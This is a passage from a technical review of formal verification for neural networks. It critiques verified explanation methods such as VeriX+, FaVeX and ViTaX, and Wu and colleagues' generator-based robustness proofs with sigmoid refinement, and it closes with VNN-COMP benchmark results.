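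Those averages leave out images with an empty explanation, whose share rose from 4% to 52.3%. If those images are counted as zero, the average falls from about 170 pixels to 61. Wu and colleagues take the smaller explanations as a sign that the network has learned which pixels contain the key information. That may be true, but adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when pixels change slightly, and this alone would make explanations smaller, whichever pixels the network relied on.

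### Is a small explanation a good one?

Wu and colleagues use size as a proxy for an explanation's quality, but admit that there is "no consensus" that it is the right measure, and suggest having people assess the explanations. Size is a reasonable way to compare two explanations of the same prediction at the same ε, since the smaller one proves that more of the input can vary without changing the prediction. It is a much weaker basis for comparing networks, because a classifier that labels every image "7" is useless but always has an empty explanation, the smallest possible.

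The VeriX+ paper acknowledges that the method does not scale to large language models and attributes this to the inherent difficulty of the problem. The paper's tests on transformers do not show otherwise. Even on small image networks, an explanation can take several minutes.

### Faster methods from other groups

Two other groups have since made verified explanations for ordinary networks faster to compute. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) run most of the checks on a smaller network. They build it by merging neurons that behave similarly and widening the output into a range guaranteed to contain the original network's output. If a check passes on the smaller network, it also holds for the original. If a check fails, they try the counterexample on the original network. If it changes the original's prediction too, the feature has to stay fixed. Otherwise,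 they split some of the merged neurons and check again.

This method cut the time by 41% on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on traffic signs, compared with one-by-one testing on the full network. It helps even more when time is short. With a limit of 100 seconds per MNIST image, the average explanation had 204 pixels instead of 409. The comparison doesn't include binary search, so it doesn't show whether the method is faster than VeriX+.

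Bassan and colleagues also ran the fairer image comparison with Anchors that the VeriX paper lacked. They used a verifier to test whether the anchors were sufficient within a fixed distance of the original image. Only 25% of the anchors were sufficient on MNIST, 17% on traffic signs and 3% on CIFAR-10. The anchors took about a second or less to compute, while the verified explanations took between two minutes and nearly three hours.

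In December 2025, De Palma and colleagues introduced FaVeX, which starts with binary search but switches permanently to testing features one by one once a single feature fails its check. It also reuses the case splits from the previous check and looks for a new counterexample near the point where the last search ended. On networks with 20 to 100 ReLUs, FaVeX was 3 to 16 times faster than binary search with the same verifier.

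The worst case for binary search is a practical problem on larger networks. De Palma and colleagues ran four tests on convolutional networks, listing undecided features separately, and binary search was slower than one-by-one testing in three of them. On an MNIST network with about 230,000 ReLUs, one-by-one testing took 7,980 seconds per image, binary search 9,165 and FaVeX 4,447. On a CIFAR-10 network of the same design, FaVeX was only 5% faster than one-by-one testing. The tenfold speedup of VeriX+ therefore seems limited to small networks, and explanations for large ones still take more than an hour per image.

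### Networks designed for explanation

Another approach is to choose a network that is easier to explain. A *neural additive model* passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results. The three-feature classifier is a simple example, with a multiplication in place of each small network. As in that classifier, freeing the least influential features first always gives a smallest explanation.

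*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an algorithm. A verifier narrows down how far each feature can lower the score until the features can be ranked, and a binary search then finds the point in the ranking where the prediction stops being secure. On a breast cancer dataset, explanations averaged 4.0 features and took 36 seconds, compared with 16.3 features and 637 seconds when features were tested one by one in order of sensitivity. On a credit dataset, the two methods gave explanations of almost the same size (3.76 and 3.82 features). On another, FICO HELOC, the new algorithm found smaller explanations but took longer (318 seconds against 250).

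These models can't represent interactions, such as a symptom that matters only in older patients. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that once even small groups of features can interact, finding a smallest explanation is as hard in the worst case as it is for general networks. The paper also gives two ways to avoid this difficulty.

One approach is to keep the interactions sparse, so that the features fall into small groups that don't interact with each other. On each of nine tabular datasets, this gave smaller explanations on average than testing features one by one, and it was the fastest method on seven. For the German credit data, the explanations contained 31% of the features, compared with 55% for one-by-one testing in order of sensitivity.

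The other is to demand a stronger guarantee that is easier to check. This guarantee has to hold even when a feature shared by two parts of the model takes a different value in each. In one of Refaeli and colleagues' examples, the two parts contribute −2 and 3 when the shared feature is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The total is always 1, so the feature is irrelevant, but it stays in the explanation because the stronger guarantee has to allow for −2 from both parts. This method was faster than one-by-one testing on eight of the nine datasets but gave the smallest average explanation on only four.

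### Explanations aimed at one mistake

Mistaking a stop sign for a 60 kph sign is far more dangerous than mistaking it for "no passing", but VeriX and VeriX+ treat all rival classes alike. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, July 2026) introduced ViTaX, which lets the user name the dangerous class. It ranks features by how strongly they push the network towards that class, then uses binary search to find how many of the top-ranked features can vary by ε before the verifier can no longer rule out the mistake.

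Wang and colleagues report that ViTaX's explanations are over 30% more faithful than those of existing methods, but its guarantee is almost the reverse of VeriX's. VeriX proves that the prediction won't change if the features in the explanation stay fixed. ViTaX proves that the features in its explanation can all vary, with everything else fixed, without the named class scoring higher than the original one. This doesn't show that those features are enough to determine the prediction, or rule out a change to a third class. A stop sign that provably won't be classified as "60 kph" could still be classified as "no passing".

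## Proving robustness to shifts learned from data

The norm balls in the VeriX and VeriX+ proofs are too small to include changes such as fog or rotation. To cover such changes, Wu and colleagues train a second network to produce the altered images.

### The learned perturbation set

The second network is a *generator*, which takes an image and a short code and outputs an altered version of the image. Different codes give different versions, such as the same photograph in thinner or thicker fog. In the experiments, the code is eight numbers.

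The generator is part of a *conditional variational autoencoder*, which learns from pairs of images, one clean and one altered. During training, an encoder receives both images and compresses the difference into a code. The generator learns to rebuild the altered image from the clean image and the code. A third part, the prior network, receives only the clean image x and predicts which codes are likely, as a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). Training pulls the encoder's codes towards this distribution, so codes drawn from it should later produce realistic alterations.

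The perturbation set of an image x̄ contains everything that the generator G can produce from codes near the mean:

$$S(\bar{x}) = \{\, G(\bar{x},\ \mu(\bar{x}) + z\,\sigma(\bar{x})) \;:\; \|z\| \le \delta \,\}$$

Here z measures how far the code lies from the mean, in standard deviations, and the radius δ limits that distance. The classifier meets the specification if it labels every image in the set correctly.

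The centre of this set, where z is 0, is the generator's average alteration of the original image, such as a digit with a typical amount of shear (a sideways slant), and not the original image itself. So δ limits how far an alteration may differ from the average one, not how strong it may be.

### Turning a shift into a norm ball

The verifier never has to describe the set of foggy images directly. Wu and colleagues feed the generator's output into the classifier and treat the two as a single network whose input is z:

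$$\|z\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; C(G(\bar{x},\ \mu(\bar{x}) + z\,\sigma(\bar{x}))) = \bar{y}$$

For any one image, μ(x̄) and σ(x̄) are constants, so verification becomes an ordinary norm-ball problem over the code, with eight variables instead of one for each of the 784 pixels.

The three-feature classifier shows why this helps. Suppose a generator turns the input (1, 1, 1) and a one-number code t into (1 + t, 1 − t, 1 − t). The score 4a + 2b + c − 4.8 is then 2.2 + t. For any t between −1 and 1, the score is at least 1.2, so the answer is always "yes". The proof for a norm ball failed just above 0.314, but here each feature can change by as much as 1 without changing the answer, because the features can move only in a fixed pattern.

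A formula can be used in place of a generator. DeepCert, a 2021 method by Barrett, Haoze Wu and others, uses hand-written formulas for changes such as haze, which blends every pixel with a fog colour. A formula is easier to interpret because its setting has a plain meaning, such as 30% haze. A generator's codes have no such meaning, but a generator can in principle cover changes that nobody knows how to write as a formula.

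Eric Wong and Zico Kolter proposed learned perturbation sets in 2020. Their guarantees rely on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and takes a vote among the resulting predictions. These guarantees hold only with high probability and apply to the vote rather than to a single run of the network. Wu and colleagues' proofs are deterministic and apply to the network itself.

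A third type of guarantee covers accuracy over a whole population. It might establish that a classifier is right on at least 80% of images from any source similar enough to the original, without guaranteeing the result for any particular image. Wu and colleagues' proofs each cover a single image, so they don't establish how often the classifier is right in fog.

### Sigmoids and false counterexamples

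Earlier researchers had also joined generators to the networks they wanted to verify, but they assumed the generators were piecewise linear. Most image generators end in *sigmoids*, functions of the form ρ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) that map any number into the range from 0 to 1 so that it can serve as the brightness of a pixel. The MNIST generators have 784 sigmoids and the CIFAR-10 generators have 3,072, one for each pixel in each colour channel. The verifier has to account for them because they are in the middle of the joined network. It could ignore sigmoids at the end of a classifier, since those don't change which score is highest.

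A ReLU splits into two linear cases, but no finite number of linear cases describes a sigmoid exactly. The verifiers that could handle sigmoids in 2022 enclosed each one between simple bounds, which they computed only once. If the bounds were too loose for a proof, the verifier could not tighten them.

Wu and colleagues' remedy is *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, a technique that other researchers had introduced in 2000 for checking conventional systems. It works as follows:

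1. Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines, using DeepPoly/CROWN.
2. Run Marabou on this looser version of the network. If Marabou proves the specification, the proof also holds for the real network, because the lines enclose everything the real sigmoids can do.
3. If Marabou finds a counterexample instead, compare the input and output of each sigmoid with the true curve. If they all match, the counterexample is real and the specification is false.
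4. If some don't match, the counterexample is false. Add a bound to the mismatched sigmoids that excludes the wrong values, and go back to step 2.

The first round adds at most 30 bounds, and the limit doubles with each further round.

### One refinement step

Suppose the input to one sigmoid lies between −2 and 2. A simple upper limit is the line through the right-hand end of the curve, (2, 0.88), with a slope of 0.105, the curve's smallest slope in this range. At an input of 0, the line allows any output up to 0.67, although the true output is 0.5. Marabou could therefore return a false counterexample in which this sigmoid outputs 0.6 for an input of 0.

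The new bound passes through the true point (0, 0.5) and has to stay on or above the curve. To the left of 0 the curve bends upwards, so a straight line from its left-hand end, (−2, 0.119), to (0, 0.5) lies above it. The slope of that line is 0.381 ÷ 2, or about 0.19. To the right of 0 the curve bends downwards, so its tangent at 0, which has a slope of 0.25, lies above it. The bound is

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.19x & \text{if } x \le 0 \\ 0.5 + 0.25x & \text{if } x > 0 \end{cases}$$

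This excludes the false point, because h(0) is 0.5. The slopes follow Wu and colleagues' recipe for a false point above the curve, and the recipe for points below it is the mirror image. A single line through (0, 0.5) couldn't stay above the curve, since it would need a slope of at most 0.19 on the left and at least 0.25 on the right. The original line still applies, and is the tighter bound for inputs above about 1.18.

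With these bounds, Marabou has to treat inputs below and above 0 as separate cases, much as it does for a ReLU. Adding such bounds everywhere from the start could create an enormous number of cases, so the method adds them only where a false counterexample makes them necessary.

Wu and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound and that each round excludes the false counterexample that prompted it. They don't prove that the rounds end. Another false counterexample may lie right next to the last one, so the procedure isn't complete.

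### How much refinement adds

To measure the benefit, Wu and colleagues looked for the largest δ at which they could prove robustness, using shear on MNIST and fog on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 correctly classified images, they raised δ in steps of 0.02 until the verifier could no longer determine within 20 minutes whether the network was robust. They compared bound propagation alone, Marabou's full search with fixed lines around the sigmoids, and the same search with refinement. The table gives the average largest δ for four of the ten pairs of networks they tested.

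| Shift | Generator and classifier | Bounds only | With search | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shear | smaller, smallest | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.157 |
| Shear | larger, largest | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.122 |
| Fog | first, first | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.287 |
| Fog | second, second | 0.120 | 0.154 | 0.172 |

Refinement raised the average δ in all ten pairs, but only by 5% to 13%, which is less than one step of 0.02. Marabou's search had already raised it by 25% to 41% over bound propagation alone. Refinement also took longer. For the first pair in the table, the average time at the largest proven δ rose from 8 seconds to 84.

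Adding bounds only where necessary seems to be the right approach. When Wu and colleagues gave every sigmoid in the MNIST generators two-piece bounds from the start, the average δ for the first pair was 0.137, slightly worse than with no extra bounds. Three-piece bounds were no better.

Refinement made a much bigger difference on ordinary norm-ball problems for networks that use sigmoids throughout than on the joined networks, where only one layer has sigmoids. PRIMA, a method that gets tighter limits by bounding several activation functions together, was tested on four networks with 99 images each. Alone, it proved robustness for 52, 57, 65 and 56 images. Adding refinement raised these counts to 65, 96, 75 and 63. The largest gain, from 57 to 96, came on the deepest of the fully connected networks, perhaps because the looseness of fixed limits accumulates from layer to layer.

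### Results by type of shift

Wu and colleagues tested ten combinations of dataset and shift, again with 100 correctly classified images and 20 minutes for each. The table shows how many images they certified, meaning they proved the classifier robust on the whole perturbation set.

| Dataset | Shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
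| MNIST | Blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

On MNIST, changes that move a digit's strokes were the hardest to certify. For shear, the number of certified images fell from 76 to 4 when δ doubled from 0.1 to 0.2. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could use such numbers to find the shifts a network is especially vulnerable to. But an image can go uncertified either because the verifier found a real counterexample or because it ran out of time. The published counts don't separate these cases, so the classifier may be robust on more images than were certified.

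### Four ways of training a classifier

The last experiment compared four training methods on MNIST with shear. ERM is ordinary training. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for patterns that hold across several different training environments. PGD is a form of adversarial training. MDA (model-based data augmentation) trains on images that a generator has altered, so it is the only method that prepares the classifier for shear. The certified shares are for the first 500 images that each classifier labelled correctly.

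| Training | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, generated images | Certified, δ = 0.05 | Certified, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| IRM | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| PGD | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| MDA | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

MDA did best, which is not surprising because it was probably trained on images from the same generator that defined the test specification. Testing the four classifiers on digits sheared by the original program, rather than by the generator, would better show whether MDA learned to handle shear, but the paper doesn't report those results.

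Wu and colleagues highlight IRM and PGD, which have almost the same accuracy on generated images but certified shares of 37.0% for IRM and 73.8% for PGD at a δ of 0.1. They conclude that accuracy is not necessarily a good proxy for robustness, and that evaluations should therefore include formal verification. This is plausible, since accuracy on samples can miss rare failures, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because IRM's low share could partly reflect a network that is harder to verify. At a δ of 0.05, the two methods are practically tied.

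### How real are the shifts?

Every shift in the experiments is synthetic, although Wu and colleagues describe them as "real-world distribution shifts". A program altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and the generators learned to imitate the program. For brightness or shear, a simple formula was already available. The case for a learned perturbation set rests on changes that have no formula, such as snow. The experiments don't include any change of this kind, though fog is the closest.

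Synthetic shifts would at least have made it easy to measure how well each generator imitates the real change. The paper offers sample pictures, which look reasonable, and a theorem by Wong and Kolter. Under the theorem, if training goes well enough, each truly altered image has, with high probability, a code within distance α of the mean, and the generator's output for that code lies within distance β of the image. This leaves two gaps. If α is larger than δ, the code may lie outside the certified radius. Even if the code lies inside, the proof covers only the generated image, and the classifier could still misclassify the real one, which may be up to β away. Adding a small norm ball around the generator's output would close the second gap but give the verifier hundreds more free inputs.

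The first gap looks serious. If codes follow the prior network's normal distribution, a single number falls within 0.1 standard deviations of its mean only 8% of the time, and within 0.5 only 38%. If one number controlled the angle of rotation, which ran from −60 to 60 degrees in training, a δ of 0.1 would cover a span of about ten degrees. If all eight numbers matter, even a δ of 0.5 covers at most about one code in 2,200. The training experiment also suggests the gap is serious. At a δ of 0.05, the certified shares for IRM and PGD are more than 11 points higher than their accuracy on generated images, presumably because the accuracy test drew on a much wider range of codes.

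Values of δ are also hard to compare. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the same δ can mean different things for different images and generators, because σ(x) scales the code. In their results, with the same classifier and type of shift, changing the generator lowered the average certified δ from 0.157 to 0.118 for shear and from 0.287 to 0.194 for fog. A worse generator can even produce a higher δ. If a generator ignored its code, it would produce the same image for every code, and if the classifier got that image right, the verifier could certify any δ. So the table of shifts doesn't show that the classifier is more robust to blur than to rotation.

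The networks are also small. The largest MNIST classifier has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and the CIFAR-10 classifiers have two convolutional layers with three filters each, followed by a layer of 25 neurons. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect faster verifiers to ease it.

Their main reply on generator quality is that a mismatch between a specification and reality is common in formal verification, and often unavoidable. They also point out that a failed proof can produce a counterexample image for a person to inspect. If the image looks realistic, the classifier is at fault, and if not, the generator needs more training. They want people to check the generators as well, in a repeated cycle of verifying and debugging.

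This works well when a proof fails, but it doesn't help when one succeeds. If a generator never produces thick fog, the verifier may prove the specification without returning any picture that would reveal the omission. Someone has to check separately that the generator covers the real changes, and a person looking at samples can spot a bad picture more easily than notice that a kind of picture is missing.

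### The benchmark in the verifier competition

The Marabou team turned the shear problem into a benchmark for the international competition. Each problem joins a generator to an MNIST classifier, and the tool must determine whether the classifier is right on every image in the perturbation set. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports the first results, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest of the three sets below. The table shows how many of the 72 problems each tool solved, by proof or by counterexample. A dash means the main results list no score for the tool on this benchmark.

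| Tool | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 72 | 71 | 72 |
| NeuralSAT | 71 | – | 72 |
| CORA | – | 71 | 72 |
| PyRAT | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Marabou | 60 | 69 | – |
| NNV | 4 | 56 | 54 |

Marabou came fourth of five tools on its own team's benchmark in 2023, and it didn't enter in 2025. α,β-CROWN solved every problem in 2023 using a different approach to curved functions. According to Brix and colleagues, α,β-CROWN's developers had just extended its case splitting from ReLUs to general nonlinear functions. Sigmoids in a generator of this size are therefore no longer much of an obstacle, and the benchmark is now too easy to rank the best tools.

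Another benchmark in the 2025 competition avoids part of the problem with δ. It joins a generator of camera images to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading, and two code numbers for changes in the surroundings. An engineer can therefore read half of the specification in metres and degrees, but the code numbers are as hard to interpret as before. Six of the seven tools solved all 60 problems.
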